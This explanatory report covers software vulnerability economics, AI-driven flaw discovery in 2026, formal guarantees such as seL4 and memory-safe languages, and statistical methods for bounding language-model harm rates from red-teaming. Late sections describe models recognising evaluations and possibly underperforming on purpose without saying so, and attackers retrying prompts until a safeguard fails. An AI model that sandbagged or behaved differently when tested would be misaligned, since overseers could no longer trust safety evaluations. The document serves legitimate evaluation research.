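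The security company VulnCheck keeps a broader list of exploited flaws, to which it had added 1,363 in 2026 by mid-November. It estimates that attackers use about 1.4% of published flaws. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks both counts, objects to dividing the number of exploited flaws by the number published. It points out that the published count has grown partly because more organizations are allowed to issue CVE numbers. The objection is fair, and a list of exploited flaws also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. Still, known attacks involve only a small fraction of published flaws.

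### Why the market accepts known kinds of flaw

A software company can repair a flaw cheaply because it writes a patch once and copies it for almost nothing, whereas Johnson & Johnson's Tylenol recall required collecting the bottles. Delaying a release can cost the company much more, since customers often settle on the product that others already use. Anderson (2001) argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* that companies therefore have good commercial reasons to release a product early and improve its security later.

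Customers do much of the work of repair. They have to test each patch, because it may break something else, and then install it. Automatic updates save them this work but can spread a mistake to many customers at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

Makers also use licence terms to limit their liability. Apache supplies Log4j "as is", with no warranty, and commercial licences often cap compensation at about the price of the product, so if a flaw in a $100 program costs a business $1 million, the maker may owe only $100. From 9 December 2026, EU member states must apply a directive that makes producers liable when defective software injures people, damages their property or destroys their personal data. Weak security can count as a defect, and a licence can't exclude the liability. But the directive doesn't cover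 businesses' financial losses, which make up much of the damage from attacks.

Buyers usually can't tell secure software from insecure software. Suppose two companies sell similar programs and one spends an extra $10 per copy on security. Both advertise their product as secure. Buyers can compare the prices but not the code, so they choose the cheaper program, and the company that spent more loses money until it cuts the extra spending. George Akerlof described the same problem in the used-car market in 1970. Airlines can rely on a regulator to check that an aircraft's design meets a minimum standard, but most software buyers have had no such guarantee.

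### Whether finding and patching makes software safer

Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, questioned whether finding and reporting flaws makes anyone safer. Publishing a flaw helps attackers break into organizations that are slow to patch. If attackers would never have found the flaw themselves, reporting it does more harm than good.

Imaginary numbers make the trade-off clearer. Suppose that publishing a flaw leads to 1,000 break-ins at slow organizations. If attackers find it first, they commit 500 break-ins in secret. Someone then notices, the flaw becomes public, and the same 1,000 follow. Let p be the probability that attackers would eventually find the flaw on their own. Then

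- reporting the flaw leads to 1,000 break-ins;
- staying silent leads to an average of p × 1,500.

Reporting is better only if p is greater than two thirds. Rescorla suspected that p was low for most flaws. If a program has very many flaws, two people who search it will seldom find the same one, and removing a few hardly slows attackers. From his data, he could not rule out that people found flaws in a given program at a constant rate, however many its makers had repaired.

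In *Milk or Wine: Does Software Security Improve with Age?*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) traced 140 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its attention to security, to the version that introduced each one. Of these, 87 were already in the code when the 7.5-year study period began. People reported fewer of these old flaws as time went on, which suggests that fewer remained. But their number fell slowly, and their median lifetime was at least 2.6 years.

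Google engineers came to a similar conclusion in 2024. They estimated that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. If the decline is exponential, the number of flaws halves every 1.7 to 2.8 years:

half-life = 5 × ln 2 ÷ ln 3.4 ≈ 2.8 years

half-life = 5 × ln 2 ÷ ln 7.4 ≈ 1.7 years

Repairs make a given piece of code safer, although this takes years. The program as a whole may not improve, because its developers keep adding new code with new flaws.

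Estimates of how often two people find the same flaw vary widely. In 2017 Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of more than 200 secret flaws and found that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of them a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris put the rate at 15% to 20% a year for a different set of flaws, most of them in browsers and phones. If a program stays in use for ten years, p is about 44% at the first rate and about 84% at a rate of 17%. In the example, reporting would be better than staying silent only at the higher rate. Both figures probably overstate the chance that an attacker finds the flaw, because the second finder may be another honest researcher.

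Log4Shell fits Rescorla's worry well, since the Board found no sign that anyone had attacked the flaw before the engineer reported it. But anyone who had found it first could have used it against almost any large organization. The case for reporting a flaw is much stronger when other people are likely to find it independently, and by 2026 AI had made that likely.

### What AI discovery changed in 2026

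In April 2026 Anthropic, an AI company, announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities by itself. According to Epoch AI, 21 well-known software organizations published more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity flaws in June as in any month before the announcement. More people had also started looking for flaws, which may explain part of the increase.

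KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVE entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker counted 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Both counts exceeded the full-year forecast of 96,000 that IT Pro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* cited in September. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of what the company is seeing to AI-assisted searches.

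Repairs have not kept up. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws that its models find in open-source software, and Openwall (2026) preserves the figures from May:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to developers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between these dates Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, and developers repaired about three. The true backlog is somewhat smaller, because some developers repair flaws without announcing it and some reports are mistaken. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they checked, but more than 3,000 findings went to developers without that check. About 30,000 more possible flaws have had no outside review.

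Large companies have more staff for this work. Microsoft repaired more than a thousand flaws in its November release, up from 622 in July, which was then a record. Anthropic also cited a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks with over five times the usual number of patches.

Flaws have become harder to keep secret until they are repaired. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that when Himanshu Anand, a security analyst, reported a serious flaw in an online shop, he learned that ten other people had reported it in the previous six weeks. He also used a language model to turn a published patch into a working attack in half an hour. In a separate case, a researcher agreed with makers of Linux systems to keep a flaw secret for five days, but within hours others had found and published the same kind of flaw.

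If attackers are likely to find a flaw anyway, a long period of secrecy protects users less. Several organizations have therefore shortened their deadlines:

| Organization | Earlier deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days, plus 30 after a patch | 90 days in all from November 2026, 60 from February 2027, 30 from January 2028 |
| Anthropic | 90 days | From January 2027, 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for others |
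| GNOME, a desktop system for Linux | 90 days | 30 days from August 2026 |

Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) explains that Project Zero ended the extra 30 days because attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so hiding the details gives users a false sense of security. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that independent discovery of the same flaws is becoming more common. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, go further and immediately publish reports that appear to come from AI, on the theory that attackers probably know about the flaw already. GNOME's security coordinator considers this too harsh on developers, according to Help Net Security's *AI-generated reports push GNOME to shorten its disclosure window* (2026).

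Software makers told Project Zero that a sudden change would expose users to unrepaired flaws. They also feared that companies would repair minor flaws that had a deadline before worse flaws that had none, or would give up on the deadline. IT Pro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that software maintainers would burn out and quit. Phasing in the change, as Project Zero is doing, answers only some of these objections.

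Getting repairs installed is a harder problem. Tuskira, which sells products for managing security risks, estimates that three to five months pass between a private report and a working repair inside a large organization, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026). With a 30-day deadline, the details would be public for two to four months of that time. Attackers are also getting faster. VulnCheck put the median time from publication to first attack at 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026. In one recent case, the first attempt to attack a controller for supermarket refrigerators came after an hour and 40 minutes.

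Shorter deadlines are probably right for software that updates itself. Such deadlines will help hospitals, factories and others that must test each patch only if defenders find ways to block an attack before the patch is ready.

### Europe's new duty to report

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act replaces some of these voluntary arrangements with legal duties. Since 11 September 2026, anyone who makes a connected product for the EU market has had to report two kinds of event: attacks that use a flaw in the product, and severe incidents that affect its security. The duty also covers products already on sale. For a flaw under attack, the timetable in ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) is

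1. an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attack;
2. a fuller notice within 72 hours of learning of it;
3. a final report within 14 days of a repair or other remedy becoming available.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened the reporting website the same day. The maker files a single report, and the site passes it to the national response teams and ENISA. The first version doesn't connect automatically to makers' own systems, so staff have to type each report into a form (Help Net Security, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, 2026).

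According to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*, makers do not have to report a flaw that nobody has attacked, however severe it is. If only 1% or 2% of flaws are attacked, makers can leave most of them unreported. The 24-hour reporting period begins once the maker is reasonably certain that an attack has happened. This duty resembles a drug company's duty to report suspected side effects, but it requires stronger evidence.

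The EU Cyber Resilience Act's main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Makers will have to assess security risks, design products to be secure, and handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* explains that medical devices, aviation products and software used only through a browser are exempt. The Act gives buyers some of the assurance the market has failed to provide, but its rules still assume that products will contain flaws, and they set no maximum failure rate.

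### Secure against every attacker within a budget

Some software has to meet a worst-case standard. The clearest example is cryptography, which keeps messages secret by scrambling them with a key. Cryptographers define security as a game. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, and the defender tosses a coin and encrypts one of them with a random secret key. The attacker then guesses which one it was. Guessing blindly succeeds half the time, so what matters is how far the attacker can do better than that. An encryption scheme is secure for a time budget t and a small number ε if, for every attacker who takes at most t steps,

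| probability of a correct guess − 1/2 | ≤ ε

"Every attacker" includes those using methods nobody has thought of yet. Cryptographers also want ε to be negligible, which means that as the key length n grows, ε shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², or any other inverse power of n.

A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Suppose an attacker has a billion machines that each try a billion keys a second. In a year they try about 3.2 × 10^25 keys, so the chance of finding the right one is

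3.2 × 10^25 ÷ 3.4 × 10^38 ≈ 9 × 10^-14

That is roughly one in 11 trillion. The same machines would try every 56-bit key, the length used in a 1970s American standard, in less than a tenth of a second. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work but adds very little to the defender's.

The definition takes the worst case over attackers but an average over keys. An attacker who tries the right key first will succeed, but cannot arrange this, because the defender chose the key at random. Averaging over keys is therefore safe against a deliberate opponent, whereas averaging over the inputs that users normally send is not, because an attacker can send others.

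The guarantee still depends on assumptions. Nobody has proved that AES, the most widely used cipher, has no shortcut. Cryptographers trust it because they have attacked it for more than 25 years without finding a practical one. Such trust can be misplaced, as it was with SIKE, a candidate for a new encryption standard. Experts had studied SIKE for years before two researchers broke it in 2022, in about an hour on a single processor core. A large quantum computer would also break several widely used schemes that are secure against ordinary computers.

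The definition doesn't cover mistakes in the software around the cipher either. From 2006 to 2008, a programming error meant that the Debian operating system could generate only about 32,000 different keys of each type and size. An attacker could quickly try them all, even though the mathematics was still correct.

### The seL4 proof

Engineers can also prove that a program does what its specification requires. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed such a proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel controls which programs can use the processor and memory, so a flaw in it can expose everything on the machine.

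The team wrote an exact mathematical description of what the kernel should do for every possible request. It then proved, with software that checked each step, that the C code never does anything the description doesn't allow. The proof covers all inputs and rules out whole classes of flaw, including writing outside reserved memory. Testing had already found 16 bugs in the C code, and the proof work uncovered another 144. Later work proved that the kernel can keep programs from altering or reading each other's data without permission, and extended the proof from the C code to the machine code for some processors.

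The original proof relied on several assumptions:

- the hardware works as its manual describes;
- the compiler translates the C code correctly, an assumption the later machine-code proof removed;
- the roughly 600 lines written in assembly language are correct;
- the code that starts the machine sets it up correctly.

The proof also doesn't cover attacks that infer secrets from how long an operation takes, such as Spectre and Meltdown, which exploit processor behaviour that the manuals didn't describe. And seL4 can isolate a faulty program but can't correct it.

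A US military research programme used the kernel on an unmanned Boeing helicopter. Professional attackers received full control of one program on the mission computer but could not break out of it or disrupt the flight. This trial is weak evidence on its own, since a better team might have succeeded, but the result is consistent with the proof.

The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years, around half of which went into tools and methods that others could reuse. Even without that half, and even if the effort per line didn't grow with size, a proof for a program of ten million lines would take more than 10,000 person-years.

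### Memory-safe languages

Ruling out one class of flaw takes less work than proving a whole program correct. In C and C++, programmers manage memory themselves, and a mistake can let an attacker read or write data outside the memory a program reserved, or reuse memory it has already released. About two thirds of the CVE entries on Anthropic's dashboard in November were memory errors of this kind, although the models may have been searching mainly in code where such errors are common.

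In a memory-safe language such as Rust, the compiler rejects code that could use memory after giving it up, and the running program stops if it tries to go past the end of a block of memory. The guarantee holds for every input. Programmers can switch off some checks in sections marked "unsafe", where they are responsible for memory safety. Google reported in 2025 that about 4% of the Rust code in Android was in such sections.

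From about 2019, Google moved new Android development to memory-safe languages and left most of the old C and C++ in place, where repairs gradually reduced the number of flaws. Memory vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% over the same period, and dropped below 20% in 2025. Google estimated that its C and C++ code had about 1,000 memory vulnerabilities per million lines. It had found one in about five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million, and caught it before release.

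That comparison exaggerates the effect of the language, because the Rust code is newer and people have had less time to find its flaws. Google's engineers may also have used Rust for different kinds of task. But these differences are unlikely to account for a factor of 5,000, and the fall in Android's total is consistent with the new code adding almost no memory errors.

Memory safety would not have prevented Log4Shell. Java is a memory-safe language, and Log4j was working as designed when it fetched code from an untrusted computer. The flaw was in the requirement, as with MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX.

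### What makes a worst-case guarantee possible

Each of these guarantees starts from an exact definition of failure. In the encryption game, the attacker succeeds or fails by a measurable margin, seL4 has a full mathematical description, and a memory-safe language has precise rules about which memory a program may use. To prove Log4j safe in this sense, someone would first have had to write down which computers it should be allowed to contact, and doing so might have exposed the flaw.

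A small interface also helps. AES takes a key and a 128-bit block and returns another 128-bit block. Programs can request only a limited set of operations from seL4, and the team could work through what each might do. But a web browser has to accept any page anyone writes and has tens of millions of lines of code, so its makers can't prove that no page will ever take control of it. Instead, they run the code that handles web pages in a restricted process, called a sandbox, which must send a request to another part of the browser to open a file or use the camera. An attacker who takes over that code still has to get through this narrower interface, which engineers can check far more thoroughly than the rest of the browser.

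## What it takes to show a failure rate for a language model

An aircraft maker starts from a limit on failures per flight hour, measures how often parts break and calculates whether the design stays within the limit. To do the same, a language model developer would first have to choose a unit of exposure, define a harm and decide how often it may occur. The example below uses a conversation as the unit and assumes that users hold 100 million conversations a day with the model. The last column gives the number of harm-free tests needed to show each rate with 95% confidence, calculated with the rule of three.

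| Harm rate per conversation | Expected harms per day | Expected harms per year | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 | 10,000 | 3.65 million | 30,000 |
| 10^-6 | 100 | 36,500 | 3 million |
| 10^-9 | 0.1 | about 37 | 3 billion |

Aviation's rate of 10^-9 would still allow about one harm every ten days. That would be excellent if the harm were an insulting answer, but alarming if it were working instructions for a biological weapon. As in aviation, the limit has to depend on how severe the harm is.

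Running enough tests is easier for this model than for an aircraft, because the model has 3 billion conversations in a month. If running and grading a test cost one cent, three million tests would cost $30,000 and three billion would cost $30 million, which a large developer could afford. Recognizing a harm when it occurs is harder. If an automatic grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, three million tests produce 3,000 false alarms for people to check. If it also misses half of the real harms, the upper limit that a clean result puts on the harm rate doubles.

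Aircraft engineers avoid most of this testing by multiplying the failure rates of independent parts. Suppose a model's refusal training fails on 1% of harmful requests, and a separate filter misses 1% of harmful answers. If the two fail independently, a harmful answer reaches the user in

0.01 × 0.01 = 10^-4

of harmful requests. But an odd wording that confuses the model may confuse the filter too. If the filter misses 20% of the answers that get past the model's training, the rate is 0.01 × 0.2, or one in 500, which is twenty times worse. The developer therefore has to test the filter on the model's actual failures. At a 1% failure rate, it takes about 10,000 harmful requests to collect 100 of them.

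### What a clean result proves

Kaur's 2026 preprint on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, calculates how far a clean result should change an evaluator's mind. The evaluator compares two possibilities. Either the model does harm at a worrying rate p, or it does harm at a lower, acceptable rate rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. If the tests are independent, all n of them come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n in the first case and (1 − rp)^n in the second. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

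(1 − p)^n ÷ (1 − rp)^n = ((1 − p) ÷ (1 − rp))^n

The evaluator multiplies the earlier odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near zero is strong evidence of safety. For the 520 prompts of AdvBench, with r = 0.5, the results are

- p = 1%: (0.99 ÷ 0.995)^520 ≈ 0.07
- p = 0.1%: (0.999 ÷ 0.9995)^520 ≈ 0.77

After seeing no harmful answers in 520, an evaluator who started with even odds would put the probability of the worrying rate at about 7% if that rate is 1%, and about 44% if it is 0.1%. At a 1% rate, the evaluator would expect about five harmful answers, so seeing none is informative. At 0.1%, the expected number is about half of one, so a clean result is likely whether or not the model is acceptable, and it tells the evaluator very little.

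A single harmful answer can be evidence that a model has the lower of two possible failure rates. If those rates are 1% and 0.5%, the evaluator expects about five harmful answers at the higher rate and about three at the lower, so seeing only one favours the lower rate. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, seeing one multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54.

Kaur also works out the lowest rate that a given number of tests can say anything useful about. Under one choice of settings, the developer can run at most 100,000 independent tests, r is 0.5, and a clean result has to cut the odds at least in half. For small p, the logarithm of the ratio is close to −n × p × (1 − r), so the limit is where

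100,000 × p × 0.5 = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

which gives p ≈ 1.4 × 10^-5, or about one in 72,000. If the worrying rate is lower than this, 100,000 clean tests cannot halve the odds. In the imaginary service with 100 million conversations a day, a model exactly at this floor would do harm about 1,400 times a day.

These settings are lenient in one respect, because evidence that only halves the odds is weak. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds. On Kaur's analysis, this regulator needs a ratio of 0.01, which takes 9,203 clean tests at a harm rate of 0.1% and 92,096 at 0.01%. The choice of r matters less, since comparing the worrying model with one that never does harm (r = 0) only halves the floor. The limit of 100,000 tests is an assumption about budgets, and a developer that could run a million would reach a floor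 one-tenth as high.

Real tests are rarely independent, since their writers often produce many prompts from one template. If the 520 prompts came in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family, the standard correction Kaur describes would divide the number of tests by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. The 520 prompts would then count as about 274 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate when no test fails would rise from 0.57% to about 1.1%.

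More skilful testing can help far more than a longer list of prompts. Suppose a red team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. The team is then one ninth as likely to fail against the unsafe model as against the acceptable one (0.1 ÷ 0.9). Getting the same evidence as such a failure from a fixed list would take about 4,400 prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. But the whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the team tries a hundred prompts, because each attempt builds on the last. The team also has to establish its 90% success rate by trying its methods on a model known to be unsafe. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

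### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Counting harmful answers discards information, because a refusal the model would give every time looks the same as one it would give 999 times in 1,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead measured the probability that each test query produces a harmful answer. It found that if p is the highest probability among n queries, −ln(−ln p) usually increases roughly in a straight line with ln n. The paper fitted this line to the ten riskiest test queries and extended it to larger values of n.

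For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries produces a harmful answer with probability 10^-6, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so with probability 10^-4. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight line continues, it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold, to about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000. The developer would forecast that the riskiest of 100,000 queries produces a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts, compared with once in 10,000 for the riskiest query tested.

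To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Some errors were much larger, so the average error was about a factor of 50. Most forecasts were for the probability of one particular harmful text, which takes little compute to calculate, rather than the probability of any harmful answer.

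The forecasts covered up to a thousand times as many queries as the tests. Forecasting for billions of queries would require extrapolating into a range that nobody has checked. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt. For ordinary misuse, it is more useful than a clean benchmark, but a developer who relies on it for a rare catastrophe has to accept a substantial chance that it underestimates the risk.

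Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a single request, using the deliberately unsafe versions of models that they built by altering internal activity. They sample answers from the unsafe version, then give each harmful answer a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. This procedure is called importance sampling. Suppose 50 of 500 answers are harmful, and each is 10,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimate is

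50 × (1 ÷ 10,000) ÷ 500 = 10^-5

Sampling 500 answers from the original model would probably have produced no harmful ones, so the rule of three would have shown only that the rate was below 0.6%. In the experiments, the weighted estimates needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match those from direct sampling, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10^-4. Some of the published estimates are as low as 5 × 10^-12, which the comparison runs could not confirm because they had only 10,000 answers per request. The estimate can also be too low if the unsafe version rarely gives a kind of harmful answer that the original sometimes gives.

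The method showed how much the wording of a request matters. The researchers had another model paraphrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat any safeguard. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for one paraphrase of it. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the risk from another. Angell and colleagues addressed this by using 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst cases among the rest. The predictions were good, but they were again tested on the same kind of request they were based on.

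Importance sampling requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. The experiments covered small models answering single requests, without the long reasoning that many newer systems do before answering.

Both methods give estimates, which can be wrong. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematically guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its word pieces. The paper's program searches for answers that are likely to be harmful and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. Any harmful answers it misses would only add to this sum, so the true probability is at least as high.

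In one experiment, the researchers asked a small Llama model for the ingredients of an explosive, and counted an answer as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 word pieces, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers and put the probability of one between zero and 5.2%. The search raised the lower limit to about 4 × 10^-7, which is enough to refute a claim that the model fails on that request less than once in a billion times. The method can't prove that a model is safe on a request, because the upper limit still comes from sampling.

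### The rates that developers publish

Developers report test results in system cards, which they publish alongside their models. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of single requests that broke its rules, compared with 97.27% for Claude Opus 4. According to *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model scored 97.84% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.27%. Although Mythos Preview was the more capable of the two, it failed more often, on 2.16% of these requests, or about one in 46.

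Nearly all of the difference came from requests about illegal and controlled substances, a category Anthropic had just added. Mythos Preview failed on more than 25% of those requests, and Opus 4.6 on fewer than 5%. The same Mythos Preview model would have scored better on a test with fewer drug questions.

These are failure rates per harmful request. To get a rate per conversation, one has to know how often users make such requests. If one conversation in 1,000 contains one, the rate for Mythos Preview would be

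0.0216 × 0.001 ≈ 2 × 10^-5

At 100 million conversations a day, that is about 2,200 failures a day. If one conversation in 100 contains such a request, the number is ten times higher. Many of these failures would hurt nobody, since an answer can break the rules without giving anyone a useful new ability. Failure rates of 1% or 2% are also high enough for ordinary tests to measure well. The three methods above matter for harms so severe that a developer would want a rate thousands of times lower.

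Some published results do not include a failure rate. OpenAI says in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and from red-teaming. This comparison shows an improvement but not how often GPT-6 Astra still fails.

Even exact counts can be hard to interpret. For Claude 2, Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% range of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But testers drew five responses to each prompt, and Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. That number is more important because users receive individual responses. Across nine developer reports, from GPT-4's to Claude Opus 4's, Kaur found only one result with exact numbers for both harmful outcomes and trials, though publishing both would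 take developers almost no effort.

### Tests that don't match real use

Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and another public test, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The test prompts scored about 0.18 for textual similarity with each other and 0.057 with the real queries. The tests therefore differ from ordinary conversation, as their designers intended, but the comparison doesn't show how closely they resemble the requests of people who want to do harm, because no large public collection of those requests exists. Kaur argues that building one should take priority over making the present tests longer. This seems right, because a model could pass a million test prompts and still fail on a type of request that makes up 1% of real use but never appears in the test.

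Developers have an advantage over outsiders because they can draw test prompts from their own records of past use, as OpenAI did for part of its comparison. But if a new model can do things the old one couldn't, people will make requests that those records don't contain.

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Aircraft parts don't have this problem, since a bolt breaks under the same load in the laboratory as in the air. Suppose an unsafe model detects 90% of tests and behaves well in all of them. Only the remaining 10% provide evidence, so 30,000 clean tests count as 3,000, and the upper limit on the harm rate is one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000. If the model detects every test, safe and unsafe models are equally likely to produce a clean result, so Kaur's ratio is 1 and further tests won't change it.

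Nobody knows what share of tests a model recognizes, so developers look for signs in the reasoning it writes out before answering. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic had another model check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its tests of Claude Opus 4.6 for dangerous capabilities. The checker looked for refusals, deliberate mistakes and any sign that the model had considered them. Anthropic thought it unlikely that a model would underperform on purpose without ever mentioning it. The blogger doubts that developers can count on models to mention it in future, and statistical analysis of test results can't resolve that doubt.

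In September 2026, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. Readers should weigh that absence alongside the failures that remain, the findings on whether the model recognizes evaluations, and the limits of monitoring. Aviation regulators can at least check a calculated failure rate of 10^-9 against service records.

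### Whether to set a numerical limit

Other industries put a number on the risk they will accept. In British nuclear power, a risk of death above 10^-4 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 10^-6 is broadly acceptable, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which require extra precautions once a model can do certain things. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) objects that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons are too vague to enforce consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 0% on stating its risk tolerance fully in numbers. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but sets no probability for it.

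Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, argue that vague and differing thresholds let each company claim to meet similar commitments while applying weaker standards. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind's threshold refers to additional expected harm, OpenAI's refers to what the model can do, and Anthropic's 2026 policy has none. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum in units of expected harm per year:

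expected harm = number of attacks × chance of success × harm per success

The harm a model adds is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it. In a hypothetical case, criminals without AI make 1,000 attacks a year, 10% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, for a total of $100 million. With AI, they make 1,200 attacks and 12% succeed, for a total of $144 million, so the model adds $44 million. The calculation then adjusts for how the developer releases the model. If restricting access to trusted customers halves the added harm, it falls to $22 million. Publishing the weights could raise it above $44 million, because users could remove the safeguards.

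The inputs are far less certain than an aircraft part's failure rate. One estimate that Anterola and colleagues use puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime without AI at about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. If a model made cybercrime 1% worse, the added harm would be $5 billion using the worldwide estimate and $166 million using the FBI figure. A limit of $1 billion a year on added harm would forbid the model under the first baseline and allow it under the second. Anterola and colleagues don't consider reported losses a fair measure of total harm. They also describe their own values for attack volumes, success rates and the effects of release as illustrations, so a regulator who copied those values into a rule would be treating guesses as measurements.

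In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) want numerical thresholds but object to letting AI companies choose them. Their paper concerns military uses, where they argue that elected representatives and regulators should decide how much risk to accept. They point to safety integrity levels, an engineering scale for how often a protective system may fail when needed. The lowest level allows failures on 1% to 10% of occasions, and the highest allows 0.001% to 0.01%. If refusing a harmful request counted as a protective system, Mythos Preview's 2.16% failure rate would fall in the lowest level. But Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that a model's safety can be assessed only for a particular use in a particular setting, so on their view even a much lower failure rate would not qualify the model for the highest level.

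The objection about guesswork is strongest for catastrophes that have never happened and weakest for harms that developers can already count. For example, developers could check a limit on how often a model gives dangerous medical advice with a few thousand well-chosen tests and a sample of real conversations. Expected-harm calculations can still be useful for rarer dangers, because a company has to state assumptions that others can dispute, but a pass or fail shouldn't depend on them alone. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too thin to propose any number. Kaur recommends that when a harm is too rare for any affordable test to detect, the developer should say that clean results can't certify that the model is safe from it, and name the other evidence it relies on.

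## How attackers who adapt affect each approach

A low harm rate in ordinary conversations is weak evidence of what an adaptive attacker could get from the model. An adaptive attacker studies a defence and changes method until something works. Against a language model, this may require only an account and time to keep trying.

### Why a low average doesn't limit an attacker

The argument runs as follows:

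1. To measure a harm rate on ordinary use, a developer weights each input by how often users send it.
2. An input that users almost never send therefore adds almost nothing to the rate, even if it produces harm every time.
3. An attacker can send any input the system accepts, however rare.
4. If a try fails, the attacker can make another, and can learn from the failure.
5. Once something works, the attacker can repeat it and tell others, who will find the same weakness in every copy of the model.

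An attacker can therefore succeed almost every time even when the measured failure rate is close to zero. For example, anyone who knew the infusion pump's one faulty setting could use it to cause an overdose.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) carefully estimates how often a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would break OpenAI's rules in ordinary use. OpenAI took a sample of real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write the last answer in each, and used an automatic grader to look for violations. It forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 answers would break its rule on harassment. When OpenAI tried the method on GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2. But any attackers in the sample had fitted their attacks to GPT-5.5, so the forecast could be accurate for ordinary users without predicting what attackers could achieve once they adapted to GPT-5.6 Sol.

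Retrying makes small probabilities large. Suppose each try has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in 3,000 tries is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^3,000 ≈ 95%

This applies the rule of three to the attacker's attempts. A program that makes one attempt every ten seconds would make 3,000 in a little over eight hours.

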